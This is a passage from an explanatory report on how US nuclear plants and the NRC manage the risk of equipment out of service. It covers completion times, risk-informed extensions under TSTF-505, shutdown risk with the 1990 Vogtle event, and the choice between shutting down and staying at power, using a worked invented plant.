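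Accumulated thresholds can react late when equipment breaks down. If the generator and the pump failed together, the plant would stay green for 18 hours at 25 times its normal risk. The delay matters less for planned work, because staff calculate the ICDP for the whole job beforehand. A plan to have both machines out for two days would be yellow from the start. Operators who use accumulated thresholds therefore have good reason to limit momentary risk too, as the guideline does with its ceiling of 10⁻³ per year. They also need a rule for when the running total resets to zero.

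Thresholds based on the ratio to the baseline can become stricter when a plant becomes safer. In the invented plant, a small job that adds 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year is green, at 1.75 times the baseline. After the fire protection work in the earlier example, the same job would be yellow, at 2.5 times the baseline, and staff would have to take more precautions even though the plant is safer. A plant whose baseline got worse would need fewer precautions for the same increase.

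Weglian suggests deriving the momentary thresholds from the accumulated ones. Yellow could begin at an increase of about 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year over the baseline, which would produce an ICDP of 10⁻⁶ in seven days. The small job in the example adds 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year and would be green both before and after the fire protection work. The generator job adds 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year and would be yellow both times.

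### Whether the NRC is changing the rule

Paragraph (a)(4) was still in force in July 2026, when the NRC's current procedure for inspecting maintenance risk took effect. The agency is rewriting many of its other regulations under Executive Order 14300, and two of its proposals concern reactor oversight.

The first, from July 2026, is the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The agency's summary of its major provisions includes a change to 10 CFR 50.59, which also covers maintenance alterations lasting more than 90 days, but does not mention the Maintenance Rule. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that, under the revised regulation, operators could use measures such as core damage frequency to show that a change does not need the NRC's prior approval. More decisions would then depend on the accuracy of each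 plant's PRA.

Hale (2026) reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that the NRC had proposed another broad overhaul in September 2026, which would apply to existing plants as well as new ones. This appears to be the rule on licensing, decommissioning and "operational oversight" listed in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Its subject is closer to the Maintenance Rule, but whether it will change paragraph (a)(4) is uncertain. The timeline gives expected dates of February 26, 2027 for the final version of the July proposal and March 31, 2027 for the rule on operational oversight.

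## How long equipment may be out of service

The technical specifications limit how long equipment may be out of service, for most equipment to a fixed number of hours or days. Since the mid-1980s the NRC has lengthened some of these limits after reviewing risk estimates, and since 2007 it has let some operators calculate their own limits.

### Fixed completion times

The regulation on technical specifications, 10 CFR 50.36, requires an operator whose equipment does not meet requirements to shut the reactor down or take whatever other steps the specifications permit, but it sets no deadlines. *Risk-Managed Technical Specifications (RMTS) Guidelines* (Pietrangelo, 2006) explains that the deadlines came with each plant's licence or later amendments to it. Engineers chose them largely by judgement, giving more important equipment shorter times. According to the NRC's 2011 guide, the usual values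 are 8, 12, 24 and 72 hours, 7 days and 14 days.

In a typical example from the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for reviewing certain licence changes, the operator has seven days to restore one subsystem that has stopped working. If the operator misses that deadline, it has 6 hours to shut the reactor down and 36 hours to bring it to a cold state.

Fixed times are easy to follow and enforce because planners can schedule around them months ahead and inspectors can check compliance with only the plant's log and a clock. For these reasons, the NRC still prefers the standard values when it approves a change.

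Their main weakness is that each time applies to one item or one system, regardless of what else is out of service. Suppose the invented plant has 72 hours to restore a diesel generator and 72 hours to restore the steam-driven pump. Three days without the generator have an ICDP of about 4.9 × 10⁻⁷, and three days without the pump about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. If both are out for the same three days, the ICDP is 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, yet the crew could still meet both deadlines. The NRC expects the time for several missing trains to be no longer than the time for one of them, but that helps only if the specifications list the combination. They may not list this one, because the generator and the pump belong to different systems.

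A fixed time limit is also the same in calm weather and in a storm, and it can force a shutdown that does not make the plant safer. Suppose a generator repair needs four days instead of three. Running the reactor at power for the fourth day has a total core damage probability of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. Shutting down avoids that risk, but operators must then take the reactor through a series of changes and keep it cool with some of the same equipment. If those steps have a higher probability of core damage than the extra day, meeting the deadline makes an accident more likely. The NRC notes that most risk estimates for a longer completion time leave out this comparison.

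### Longer times approved with risk figures

An operator who wants a longer time can ask the NRC to amend the licence. Regulatory Guide 1.177 describes how to support such a request with risk estimates. The limits below come from the 2011 edition, which the NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.177, Revision 2* (2021) replaced. They apply to the ICCDP, which is the added core damage probability if the equipment is out for the whole proposed time, and to the corresponding figure for a large early release.

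| Change to the completion time | Added core damage probability | Added probability of a large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| One-time | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| One-time, with effective measures to reduce the added risk | Below 10⁻⁵ | Below 10⁻⁶ |

The NRC took these numbers from section 11 of the Maintenance Rule guideline, so that the level at which extra precautions begin is also the limit for a permanent change. A permanent change must also pass a test of how much it raises the plant's yearly core damage frequency, because technical specifications do not usually restrict how often equipment goes out of service. An operator could use a longer deadline once in ten years or four times a year. A one-time change does not raise that frequency permanently, and the operator often knows in advance what else will be out of service, so the NRC accepts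 a larger risk if the operator takes precautions.

Losing a generator raises the invented plant's core damage frequency by 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year, so its owner could justify a permanent completion time of about six days. The 14 days in the earlier example would produce more than twice the permitted ICCDP. To get 14 days permanently, the owner would first have to bring the increase below about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per year, perhaps by installing another generator. For a one-time repair with effective precautions, the limit would be about 61 days.

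The NRC calls its numbers approximate, so an ICCDP of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ would not automatically rule out a request. A figure of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would not guarantee approval either, because the agency tells operators not to submit requests that rest on PRA results alone. Operators must also show that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several independent ways to prevent an accident or limit its effects. The NRC requires this because neither a PRA nor a traditional engineering analysis can include unforeseen failures.

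Analysts also have to guess how people will behave under the new deadline. They have records of how long repairs take when the limit is 72 hours, but none for a limit of 14 days. Crews may take longer over repairs when the limit allows it, and operators often ask for longer deadlines so that they can move planned maintenance from refuelling stops to periods when the reactor is running. The NRC advises analysts to assume that the equipment fails and needs repair as often as before. It expects this assumption to overstate the yearly risk slightly, because better maintenance might make breakdowns rarer.

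### Three tiers of protection

The ICCDP measures the added risk from losing one piece of equipment, assuming everything else is in an average state. To address riskier combinations of outages, the NRC divides the operator's task into three tiers.

Tier 1 is the risk calculation. The operator estimates the ICCDP and the change in yearly core damage frequency, makes the same estimates for large early releases, and shows that the PRA is good enough for the purpose. The larger or more uncertain the risk increase, the more rigorous the PRA has to be.

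In Tier 2, analysts assume that the equipment is already out of service and look for other outages that would sharply raise the risk. They can compare the added risk from each combination with the Tier 1 limits. If the invented plant had a seven-day completion time for its generator and the pump were also out for those seven days, the added core damage probability would be 9.2 × 10⁻⁶, about nine times the limit. The owner would need a rule against planning work on the pump during a generator outage. Such rules cover only planned maintenance because they cannot prevent equipment from failing.

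Tier 3 is a continuing programme for assessing the plant's actual configuration. The NRC requires it because analysts cannot list every dangerous combination a plant might enter over many years. The programme builds on assessments the Maintenance Rule already requires, and plant staff use it before planned outages and again when something else breaks. An operator may not need Tier 3 for a particular change if the Tier 2 search finds no dangerous combinations.

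Operators can support a request by offering extra precautions, such as testing the second generator before dismantling the first. A precaution counts only if the plant's risk estimate does not already include it, and it becomes part of the licensing basis if the NRC approves the change. The NRC warns against relying too heavily on such precautions. Testing a generator or briefing a crew depends on people doing it every time, while a permanently installed spare generator adds protection of its own.

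### A two-month repair at Palo Verde

In December 2016 an emergency diesel generator at Unit 3 of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona broke down during a test. The completion time was 10 days, much shorter than the repair would take. The NRC extended it to 21 days and then, in January 2017, to 62 days, which allowed the reactor to keep running during the repair.

For a 62-day outage to stay below the one-time limit of 10⁻⁵, the core damage frequency can rise by no more than about 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year. The invented plant would slightly exceed the limit, with an added probability of core damage of 1.02 × 10⁻⁵. If its analysts also allowed for a 2 percent chance that the cause of the breakdown had disabled the second generator, that generator's chance of failing would rise from 2.6 to 4.6 percent. On the earlier assumption that all the added risk comes from accidents in which the second generator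 also fails, the added probability would rise in proportion, to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. Whether an extension this long stays within the limit therefore depends heavily on the plant's other protection and on what engineers learn about the failure.

One argument for such an extension is that the plant would still need the generators after a shutdown. The NRC lists them among the systems that matter for removing heat after a reactor stops, and it lets operators compare the risk of continuing to run with the risk of shutting down. The extension also ends when the repair is finished, so it does not raise the plant's risk in later years.

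The first argument against allowing two months is the loss of redundancy. If the grid and the second generator both failed in that time, the unit could be left without its own emergency diesel power, and the first breakdown is a reason to examine the second generator closely. Temporary equipment can reduce this risk, though by an uncertain amount. Even if shutting down is also risky, the NRC cautions that when every option carries a large risk, the operator should look for ways to reduce it before asking for more time.

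### Completion times that operators calculate

The industry wanted operators to be able to set repair deadlines based on the plant's configuration, without a separate licence amendment for each long repair. The Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline NEI 06-09, which the NRC approved in May 2007, describes the method. The NRC must still amend a plant's licence once before the operator can use the method, and the amendment lists the equipment covered.

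The original completion time stays in the licence as the "front stop", and an operator who finishes within it need not calculate a new one. If the work will take longer, the operator can use a risk-informed completion time, which ends when the ICDP reaches 10⁻⁵ or the added probability of a large early release reaches 10⁻⁶. *Assessing the Impact of TSTF 505 Initiative 4b Risk-Informed Completion Times*, an NRC paper by Zoulis, gives these limits for a plant whose total core damage frequency is below 10⁻⁴ per year. The equipment must be back in service within 30 days, the "back stop", even if the calculation allows longer.

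Pietrangelo's 2006 draft of the guideline keeps the Maintenance Rule's thresholds, so risk management actions start at an ICDP of 10⁻⁶. The draft makes the upper threshold of 10⁻⁵ binding, whereas under the Maintenance Rule it is only guidance for planned work. An operator who reaches it has missed the completion time and must take the next step in the technical specifications, which is usually to shut down.

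The limit is also ten times the one for a permanent change under Regulatory Guide 1.177. An operator with a calculated completion time can repeatedly accept a risk increase that the older approach allowed only for a one-time change with precautions. In return, the operator must track the plant's actual configuration, take precautions and keep a running total of the risk from these extensions.

### Recalculating after a second failure

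A calculated completion time is valid only for the configuration that staff put into the model. The NRC's template requires operators to recalculate before they make any planned change. After an unplanned change, they must recalculate within 12 hours or the ordinary completion time, whichever is shorter. They do not have to recalculate if the change lowers the risk and would lengthen the calculated completion time.

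In the running example, the steam-driven pump fails five days into the planned generator job. If both machines have an ordinary completion time of 72 hours, the generator job has already passed that limit and is under a calculated completion time when the pump fails.

| Time since the generator went out | What happens | ICDP so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | The ordinary completion time ends and the calculated one applies | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
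| 5 days | The pump fails | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 days and about 3.2 hours | Risk management actions are due | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 days and 12 hours | Staff must have a new completion time | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 12 days | The new completion time ends | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Before the pump failed, the crew had until day 30. Now they have until about day 12, which is about seven days after the failure. If they repair the pump within one day, the ICDP is 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ and grows slowly again. The calculated limit then moves to about day 54, so the 30-day maximum applies again. Planners can use such figures to decide which machine to repair first.

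The plant reaches the level for precautions almost nine hours before the deadline for recalculating. Staff who waited the full 12 hours to recalculate could therefore start the precautions late, although the Maintenance Rule separately calls for prompt reassessment of a changed configuration. In most configurations, the delay uses little of the allowance. Even with an increase of 10⁻³ per year, 12 hours add only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The delay would matter much more after a failure that left the plant with almost no protection.

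If the new completion time is shorter than the time already elapsed, the operator has missed it immediately, and the time allowed for shutting down starts to run. This could happen to a crew on day 20 of a slow, low-risk job if one more piece of equipment fails. With the pump and the generator both out from day 20, the invented plant would have about five days left, and a worse combination of outages could leave none.

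### When the 30-day maximum comes first

The 30-day maximum applies whenever the increase in core damage frequency is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, because the ICDP then takes more than 30 days to reach 10⁻⁵. Most of the invented plant's single outages cause increases below this level.

| Out of service | Increase (per year) | Time to reach an ICDP of 10⁻⁵ | Completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
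| Pump | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 122 days | 30 days |
| Generator, planned work | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 61 days | 30 days |
| Generator, breakdown with a possible common cause | 1.06 × 10⁻⁴ | 34 days | 30 days |
| Generator and pump | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.6 days | 7.6 days |

By day 30 of the planned generator job, the ICDP is 4.9 × 10⁻⁶, about half the limit. If the model is right, the crew could work for another month without exceeding the limit, and shutting the reactor down on day 30 might add risk.

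The main reason to keep a fixed maximum is that the model may be wrong or incomplete. If removing a piece of equipment adds only 10⁻⁶ per year to the estimated core damage frequency, the calculation alone would allow it to stay out of service for ten years. The plant would in effect have lost that equipment permanently, based on one estimate and without the review that a permanent change requires. The designers may have included the equipment for an event that the PRA underestimates or leaves out. A maximum limits how long the plant goes without it, even if nobody has noticed the error.

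The 30-day limit, like the older completion times, is a round number that people can remember and check. Nothing in the risk calculation makes 30 days more correct than 20 or 45. The limit applies only to a single outage, so it does not stop an operator from restoring a machine and taking it out of service again the following month.

### From South Texas to a suspended template

The South Texas Project plant was the first to use the method across its technical specifications. The NRC approved its request on July 11, 2007, two months after approving the guideline. The reactor owners' groups, through their joint Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF), wrote a template so that other plants would not have to write their requests from scratch. The NRC announced in March 2012 that the template, TSTF-505, was available.

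In November 2016 the NRC suspended its approval. The agency explained in a letter to the task force, *Issues with Technical Specifications Task Force Traveler TSTF-505, Revision 1* (2016), that the template omitted many of the conditions it had attached to the guideline in 2007. NRC staff had noticed the omissions while reviewing requests from individual plants.

One problem was that the guideline let operators count a damaged system as functional if it could still perform the function required in the PRA. The NRC had accepted this only if the system could also meet the stricter requirements of the plant's design analysis, for example by performing as well as one complete train. But the template allowed a calculated completion time even when the emergency cooling system could supply less water than one full train. In a PRA, that smaller flow might count as enough to prevent core damage in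 some accidents, but the plant would no longer meet the regulation on emergency cooling.

The template also let operators calculate a completion time in conditions that had previously required a shutdown. For example, under the earlier specifications, operators had to start shutdown steps immediately if they lost three or more required sources of electricity.

The NRC's clearest example involved both emergency diesel generators. Under the standard specifications, an operator who loses both has two hours before starting to shut down. Because the grid can still supply the plant, an operator might argue that the safety function of supplying power had not been lost. This argument hardly mattered under the old rules, since it only changed the limit from one hour to two. The NRC warned that under the template, an operator could choose to take both generators out of service for up to 30 days, depending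 on the risk estimate.

The risk limit would have shortened that time at many plants, but it would still have been far longer than two hours. In the invented plant, losing one generator adds 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year when the other has a 2.6 percent chance of failing. On the same assumption as before, having both out would add about 2.3 × 10⁻³ per year. That rate is above the Maintenance Rule guideline's ceiling of 10⁻³ per year, so operators should think carefully before choosing to take both out. But under the ICDP limit alone, they could run the reactor with no emergency diesel power for about 38 hours before the ICDP reached 10⁻⁵.

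A supporter of calculated times could reply that, by the PRA's measure, 38 hours at this level are no worse than 61 days with one generator out. The NRC objected that the operators had not shown that the plant would keep enough defence in depth and safety margin. None of the five requests then under review included the information needed to show this. The plant would rely entirely on the grid and one type of pump, and if the estimate for either were wrong, the real risk could be much higher than calculated.

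The NRC did not reject the method itself. It continued to review the requests it had already received, plant by plant, and still expected calculated completion times to reduce the number of plant disturbances. It also suggested that further analysis might justify extra time, perhaps up to 24 hours, in conditions that allowed only a short time to prepare for shutdown.

### The revised template

Industry representatives met the NRC in December 2016. In a draft reply to the suspension, the TSTF proposed that operators leave out every condition in which all trains of a required system were unavailable, and that the industry handle those conditions later in a separate template. It listed the entries to omit for each standard reactor design, including the loss of both diesel generators.

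The second revision, dated July 2018, follows that approach. A draft of it, TSTF's *Provide Risk Informed Extended Completion Times*, does not let operators calculate a completion time when the remaining equipment can no longer perform a safety function. The loss of both diesel generators is one such case, even if the grid is working. The draft also excludes equipment that already has a completion time of 30 days or more, equipment whose loss requires immediate action, and equipment whose effect on core damage or large releases cannot be calculated. The NRC completed its model evaluation of the revised template in November 2018.

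As a result, a plant now has two types of limit. The calculation determines how long it may run with reduced redundancy, and a fixed rule prevents the operator from using the calculation to justify running without a safety function. The operator can still spend longer in a state where one more failure would remove that function. The NRC tells its inspectors that this is a consequence of approving the method.

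The industry has since revised the programme again through a template called TSTF-591. According to the TSTF (2024), the NRC issued its final evaluation in December 2023. The NRC's *Draft Model Safety Evaluation* describes a new requirement for operators to send the agency a report before they use a newly developed risk method to calculate a completion time. The method must first pass an independent review by other specialists, but it does not need NRC approval. Operators do need approval to change how they account for whole groups of hazards, such as fires or earthquakes.

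The method has spread well beyond its first plant. After the 2018 revision, Zoulis wrote that many US operators were adopting risk-informed programmes of this kind. The NRC's 2026 manual on maintenance mistakes covers plants that use TSTF-505.

### What longer outages could do to average risk

Zoulis tested how much the plants' average risk might rise if operators used the extra time. He used the NRC's risk models of nine plants, belonging to seven operators that had adopted the method or planned to, and increased the share of the year that equipment spends in testing and maintenance.

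| Time out of service for testing and maintenance | Rise in average core damage frequency across the nine plants |
|---|---|
| Twice the usual time | 12 to 49 percent |
| Five times the usual time | 49 to 291 percent |
| 30 days a year for each item | 265 to 1,003 percent |

The last case is deliberately extreme. Operators cannot keep important equipment out of service for 30 days if the calculated limit is shorter, and the Maintenance Rule requires them to control how often equipment is unavailable. Zoulis expects many operators to finish most work within the ordinary completion times. The models also leave out the benefit of risk management actions, and for the two plants with the largest increases, they include combinations of outages that the technical specifications would prevent.

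Even so, the results for less extreme cases vary widely. With five times the usual maintenance, one plant's core damage frequency rose from 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ per year. At three of the nine plants, the rise exceeded 10⁻⁵ per year, the NRC's guideline for a permanent change. Zoulis replies that the guideline is not a hard limit and that the largest rise was only about twice the guideline.

He is less convincing about the 30-day case. He concludes that the plants would still be below the NRC's thresholds, but in his results every plant exceeds the guideline of 10⁻⁵ for the increase, and one slightly exceeds 10⁻⁴ for the total. The calculation estimates what could happen, but the actual effect depends on how often operators use the extra time and for which equipment.

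## Managing risk when the reactor is shut down

An operator who misses a completion time must usually shut the reactor down. Stopping the chain reaction rules out some accidents, but the fuel still produces heat, and during an outage the plant may have fewer ways to remove it than at full power. The NRC's *Shutdown and Low-Power Operation at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (1993) traced most of the weaknesses it found to the "false premise that 'shutdown' means 'safe.'"

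Operators save much of their maintenance for outages, so several backups may be out of service at once. The rules allowed this because the standard technical specifications assumed that every shutdown condition was less risky than running at power. Crews may also open the reactor's cooling system and the containment building to reach equipment, which weakens both barriers beyond the fuel tubes.

In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common US type, shutdown risk is concentrated in a state called mid-loop. Operators drain the reactor until the water is only partway up the large pipes that connect to the vessel, usually so that crews can work on the steam generators. The remaining water heats up quickly if cooling stops, and if the level falls slightly too far, the cooling pumps draw in air or steam and stop working. The Waterford plant lost cooling this way in 1986. The water boiled about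 45 minutes later, and staff took three hours to restore cooling.

The owner of the Seabrook plant estimated a core damage frequency of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year from accidents during shutdown and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ from accidents at full power. Reactors run for most of the year, so the risk per hour was probably higher during shutdown. If Seabrook was shut down for a tenth of the year, an hour of shutdown was nearly four times as risky as an hour at full power.

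### The loss of power at Vogtle

On March 20, 1990, Unit 1 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia was about four weeks into a refuelling outage. According to the NRC's preliminary account, *Information Notice No. 90-25* (1990), crews had dismantled one of the unit's two emergency diesel generators. They had also taken one of two transformers out of service, so the other supplied both sets of safety equipment from the grid. The water level was at mid-loop, and the water was about 90 °F (32 °C). The bolts on the reactor vessel's lid were not fully tight, and two containment hatches were open.

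At about 9:20 a.m., a truck carrying fuel and lubricants backed into a support for the power line to that transformer. The line short-circuited, and the pump cooling the reactor fuel stopped. The standby pump had no power either, because its generator had been dismantled.

The other generator started automatically but stopped after 80 seconds. About 18 minutes after the first start, operators reset its controls and it started again, but it stopped after 70 seconds. At 9:40 they declared a site area emergency, the second most serious of four US emergency classes. At 9:56 they started the generator by hand in a mode that bypasses most of its automatic shut-off signals. This time it kept running, and cooling resumed.

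The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #45*, an advocacy group's account of the event, attributes the generator's failure to a faulty sensor in its cooling system. The sensor had failed 69 times since 1985, and nobody had fixed it.

In the 36 minutes without cooling, the water warmed to 136 °F (58 °C). At that rate it would have started to boil at around 10:55, about 95 minutes after the truck hit the support. Staff finished closing the containment at 11:03. They may have worked less urgently once cooling was back, but in a longer blackout the water could have boiled while the containment was still open.

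Vogtle had other sources of electricity throughout. The grid was still supplying less important equipment in Unit 1, and Unit 2 lost power only briefly. But the plant's design made it hard to connect either source to Unit 1's safety equipment, and staff had no procedure for doing so.

NRC analysts put the event's conditional core damage probability at about 10⁻³, meaning that once the power had failed, the chance of core damage was roughly one in a thousand. An ICDP for that day's maintenance would have been much lower, because it would also have accounted for how unlikely the power failure was.

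### What changed afterwards

The NRC (1990) announced that its investigators considered the incident preventable because earlier events had given enough warning. The agency had described one such event, at the Palisades plant, in a 1984 notice. During an outage, while the reactor was empty of fuel, staff deliberately cut off outside power, which stopped the only available cooling-water pump. The only available diesel generator depended on that water, so it overheated and the plant lost all its alternating-current power.

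At Vogtle, the owner's review team made recommendations on the order of outage jobs, conditions at mid-loop and the testing of diesel generators after maintenance, according to a letter in the NRC's files. The NRC also began a broader study, published in 1993. Its staff visited 11 plant sites during outages and found that safety practices varied widely. Susquehanna had written safety principles and a team dedicated to improving its outage programme, while other plants relied on individual judgement. Several operators felt pressure to make outages shorter than the NRC staff thought prudent.

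The industry's main response was NUMARC 91-06, a guideline from December 1991 on planning outages and protecting the functions that keep the fuel safe. It drew on past shutdown events, analysis of vulnerabilities and operators' experience (Pietrangelo 1992, *Development of NUMARC 91-06, 'Guidelines for industry actions to assess shutdown management'*). All US plants had adopted it by December 1992. The NRC welcomed the guideline but noted that it contained no specific safety criteria.

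NRC staff also drafted a separate shutdown rule, which they presented to the agency's commissioners in 1997. A later NRC inspection tool still described it as proposed. The 1999 amendment to the Maintenance Rule made clear that the duty to assess maintenance risk also applies during shutdown.

### Counting the remaining protection

Most US plants assess shutdown risk without PRA. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Shutdown Configuration Risk Management Guidelines* (2015) reports that several plants had numerical shutdown models but the vast majority used qualitative ones. Numerical models are hard to build because the plant's configuration changes constantly and the outcome depends heavily on what people do. When the NRC analysed ten shutdown events, it had no good model of how staff would respond over 6 to 24 hours. For two of them, changing the assumed chance of a failed recovery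 by a factor of three greatly affected the result.

The qualitative method starts from what is still available, whereas assessments at power usually start from what is missing. The Nuclear Energy Institute takes five key safety functions from NUMARC 91-06, the four that staff also consider at power and the supply of electricity:

- Removing heat. Staff consider how soon the water would boil and how soon the fuel would be uncovered if cooling stopped.
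- Keeping enough water in the reactor. Opening the wrong valve can drain it.
- Supplying electricity. Work in the switchyard can cut off outside power.
- Preventing a chain reaction. The water in a pressurized-water reactor contains boron, which absorbs neutrons, so adding plain water by mistake weakens this protection.
- Containing radioactive material. If the building is open, crews must be able to close it in time.

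Staff count the remaining ways to perform each function and assign it a colour from green to red. They prepare contingencies where little protection remains.

Suppose the invented plant is at mid-loop, with one diesel generator dismantled and one of its two grid connections out of service. Its staff rate each function by how many ways to perform it remain: green for three or more, yellow for two, orange for one and red for none.

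| Function | What remains | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Removing heat | Two electric cooling pumps | Yellow |
| Keeping enough water | Two electric pumps and a tank that drains into the reactor by gravity | Green |
| Supplying electricity | One grid connection and one generator | Yellow |
| Preventing a chain reaction | Locked valves on the plain-water pipes and two electric pumps that can add boron | Green |
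| Containment | One crew that can close the open hatch | Orange |

Before draining the reactor, planners could ban vehicles from the switchyard, test the remaining generator and write a procedure for connecting another power source. They could also arrange a backup way to close the hatch, such as the small generator the Oconee plant had to power its hatch winches if the main supply failed. A better option might be to postpone the electrical work until the reactor is refilled, when staff would have much more time to respond to a loss of cooling.

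At Vogtle, the same count would have shown that there were only two power sources while the reactor held little water and the containment was open. It would not have revealed the generator's faulty sensor. But staff should consider how reliable the equipment is as well as how much is available, as they do when the reactor is at power, and they should have given less weight to a generator with that history.

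### What the colours miss

The table lists six electric pumps, but they all depend on the same two power sources. If both failed, staff could add water to the reactor only from the gravity tank. At Palisades, the generator relied on a pump that needed outside power. A mistake in a procedure can also disable several systems at once. The NRC's *Nine Mile Point Nuclear Station, Units 1 and 2* describes how Unit 1 lost all shutdown cooling in April 2013 because staff had inadequate procedures for recovering from a loss of control power.

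A simple count also leaves out how much time staff would have to respond. In a study of the Surry plant for the NRC, one mid-loop state with hot fuel contributed 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year to the core damage frequency, while another with much cooler fuel contributed 4.7 × 10⁻⁷. A scheme that counted only pumps and generators could give both the same colour. The Nuclear Energy Institute's questions about boiling times address this, but each plant has to decide how much the answers affect the colour.

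Plants also differ in how they combine the colours. The example plant would be orange overall if it reported its worst colour, but yellow if it averaged all five. EPRI recommends separate ratings for fuel protection, support systems and containment. Under its proposed rules, the example plant would be green for fuel protection, because two greens outweigh the yellow for heat removal. This seems lenient for a reactor at mid-loop, although EPRI lets plants choose a more severe colour and never allows averaging to lower an orange or red. Its 2011 survey found that plants that seemed similar and used similar methods often reported quite different colours.

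The colours have no unit, so staff cannot add a yellow week of shutdown to the risk from maintenance at power to get a total for the year. They also cannot tell from colours alone whether a plan with 12 hours of orange is safer than one with five days of yellow, whereas an operator with a PRA could compare the two plans' ICDPs. The NRC has a related problem when it judges maintenance mistakes, because its numerical scale does not apply to operators who assess risk only qualitatively, unless the agency has adequate figures of its own.

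The method is still useful for finding a function with little protection left, including one that no PRA covers. Planners can use it months before an outage, while they can still reschedule the work.

### When shutting down is the riskier choice

Taking a reactor from power to shutdown carries its own risk, which engineers call transition risk, as in the earlier example of the four-day generator repair. The NRC recognised the problem as Generic Issue 59, noting that shutting down might even require the broken equipment to operate.

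In *Technical Specification Action Statements Requiring Shutdown* (1993), Mankamo, Kim and Samanta studied for the NRC whether it is safer to shut down a reactor or keep it running during a repair, using the heat-removal systems of a boiling-water reactor. In *Probabilistic Analysis of Limiting Conditions for Operation Action Requirements* (1995), they warned that shutting down may be as risky as continuing to run, or riskier, if the systems needed for shutdown are faulty.

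To compare the two options, analysts estimate the total probability of core damage for each over the same period. For a repair lasting time *d*:

Risk of staying at power = *f*ₚ × *d*

Risk of shutting down = *T* + *f*ₛ × *d*

Here *f*ₚ and *f*ₛ are the core damage frequencies at power and in shutdown with the equipment out of service, and *T* is the probability of core damage while shutting down and restarting. *T* is the same however long the repair takes, so shutting down makes most sense for long repairs.

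With a generator out, the invented plant has a core damage frequency of 8 × 10⁻⁵ per year at power. Suppose this frequency is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year in shutdown and *T* is 5 × 10⁻⁷.

| Remaining repair time | Stay at power | Shut down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 days | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The two options carry equal risk when the repair takes *T* / (*f*ₚ − *f*ₛ), or about 3.7 days. If the broken equipment matters more in shutdown than at power, *f*ₛ may be higher than *f*ₚ, and staying at power is safer however long the repair takes. The choice is harder when the repair time is uncertain, because an operator who waits ten days for a part and then has to shut down anyway takes on the risk of both the wait and the transition. A plant that rates shutdown risk only by colour cannot make this comparison, because it has no estimate of *f*ₛ or *T*.

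An operator may also be able to stop at hot shutdown, where the chain reaction has ended but the reactor is still hot. Some backup pumps run on steam, so they can work only while the reactor is hot. The Technical Specification Task Force's *Change in Technical Specifications End States* proposed letting plants stop at hot shutdown for many equipment faults. It cited shorter outages as the benefit, so operators had a commercial reason to want the change as well as a safety reason.

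This kind of comparison shows which option is less risky, but not whether either is acceptable. A paper that Mankamo co-wrote gives the example of the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies the steam generators when the main pumps stop. Failures in it create substantial risk whether the reactor keeps running or shuts down. If the core damage probability were 3 × 10⁻⁵ for staying at power and 4 × 10⁻⁵ for shutting down, staying would be better, but both figures would still be high. As with the long repair at Palo Verde, the operator should look for ways to reduce the risk, such as bringing in temporary equipment or repairing one pump first. Some technical specifications already require operators to repair one train immediately if the whole system fails.

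## Whether a limit on each increase also limits the total

Most of the limits described so far apply to one outage at a time. An operator could meet them every time and still add a lot of risk over a year, because the total also depends on the number of outages. A risk budget would limit the total by capping the accident probability a plant may accumulate over a stated period. The NRC does not use the term, and only one of its requirements works much like a budget.

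### What each kind of limit allows over a year

A per-entry limit caps the risk added each time equipment goes out of service. For a permanent completion time, the cap is an added core damage probability of 10⁻⁶. Ten outages in a year, each at the cap, would add 10⁻⁵.

A momentary limit caps the core damage frequency at any given time. The Maintenance Rule guideline advises plants not to exceed 10⁻³ per year. For plants that calculate their own completion times, the NRC's template prohibits exceeding that ceiling voluntarily.

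A yearly limit caps the sum of all increases over twelve months. The table shows how much risk the invented plant, with its baseline of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, could add in a year if only one limit applied.

| Only limit in force | Most the plant could add in a year |
|---|---|
| Each generator outage stays below 10⁻⁶ | Almost 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A running total stays below 10⁻⁶ and resets every week | About 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
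| Core damage frequency stays below 10⁻³ per year | About 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The sum over a year stays below 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |

To reach the first figure, the crew would take a generator out for six days, return it to service for an hour and take it out again, about 60 times a year. Each outage would stay within the limit, but the plant's risk would be nearly as high as if the generator had been permanently removed. With the weekly reset, the added risk is still more than twice the baseline.

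No operator runs a plant like this. If each of the invented plant's generators were out for 1.4 percent of the year, the US average in Ma's data, the two together would add only about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC defended its per-entry limits in 2011 partly by saying that plants enter these conditions infrequently. But longer deadlines could change operators' behaviour, and Zoulis tested that possibility.

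### Whether risks from separate outages add up

The NRC's 2011 guide is right that analysts should not add ICCDPs, since each one assumes that its outage happens. But the risk from separate outages still accumulates.

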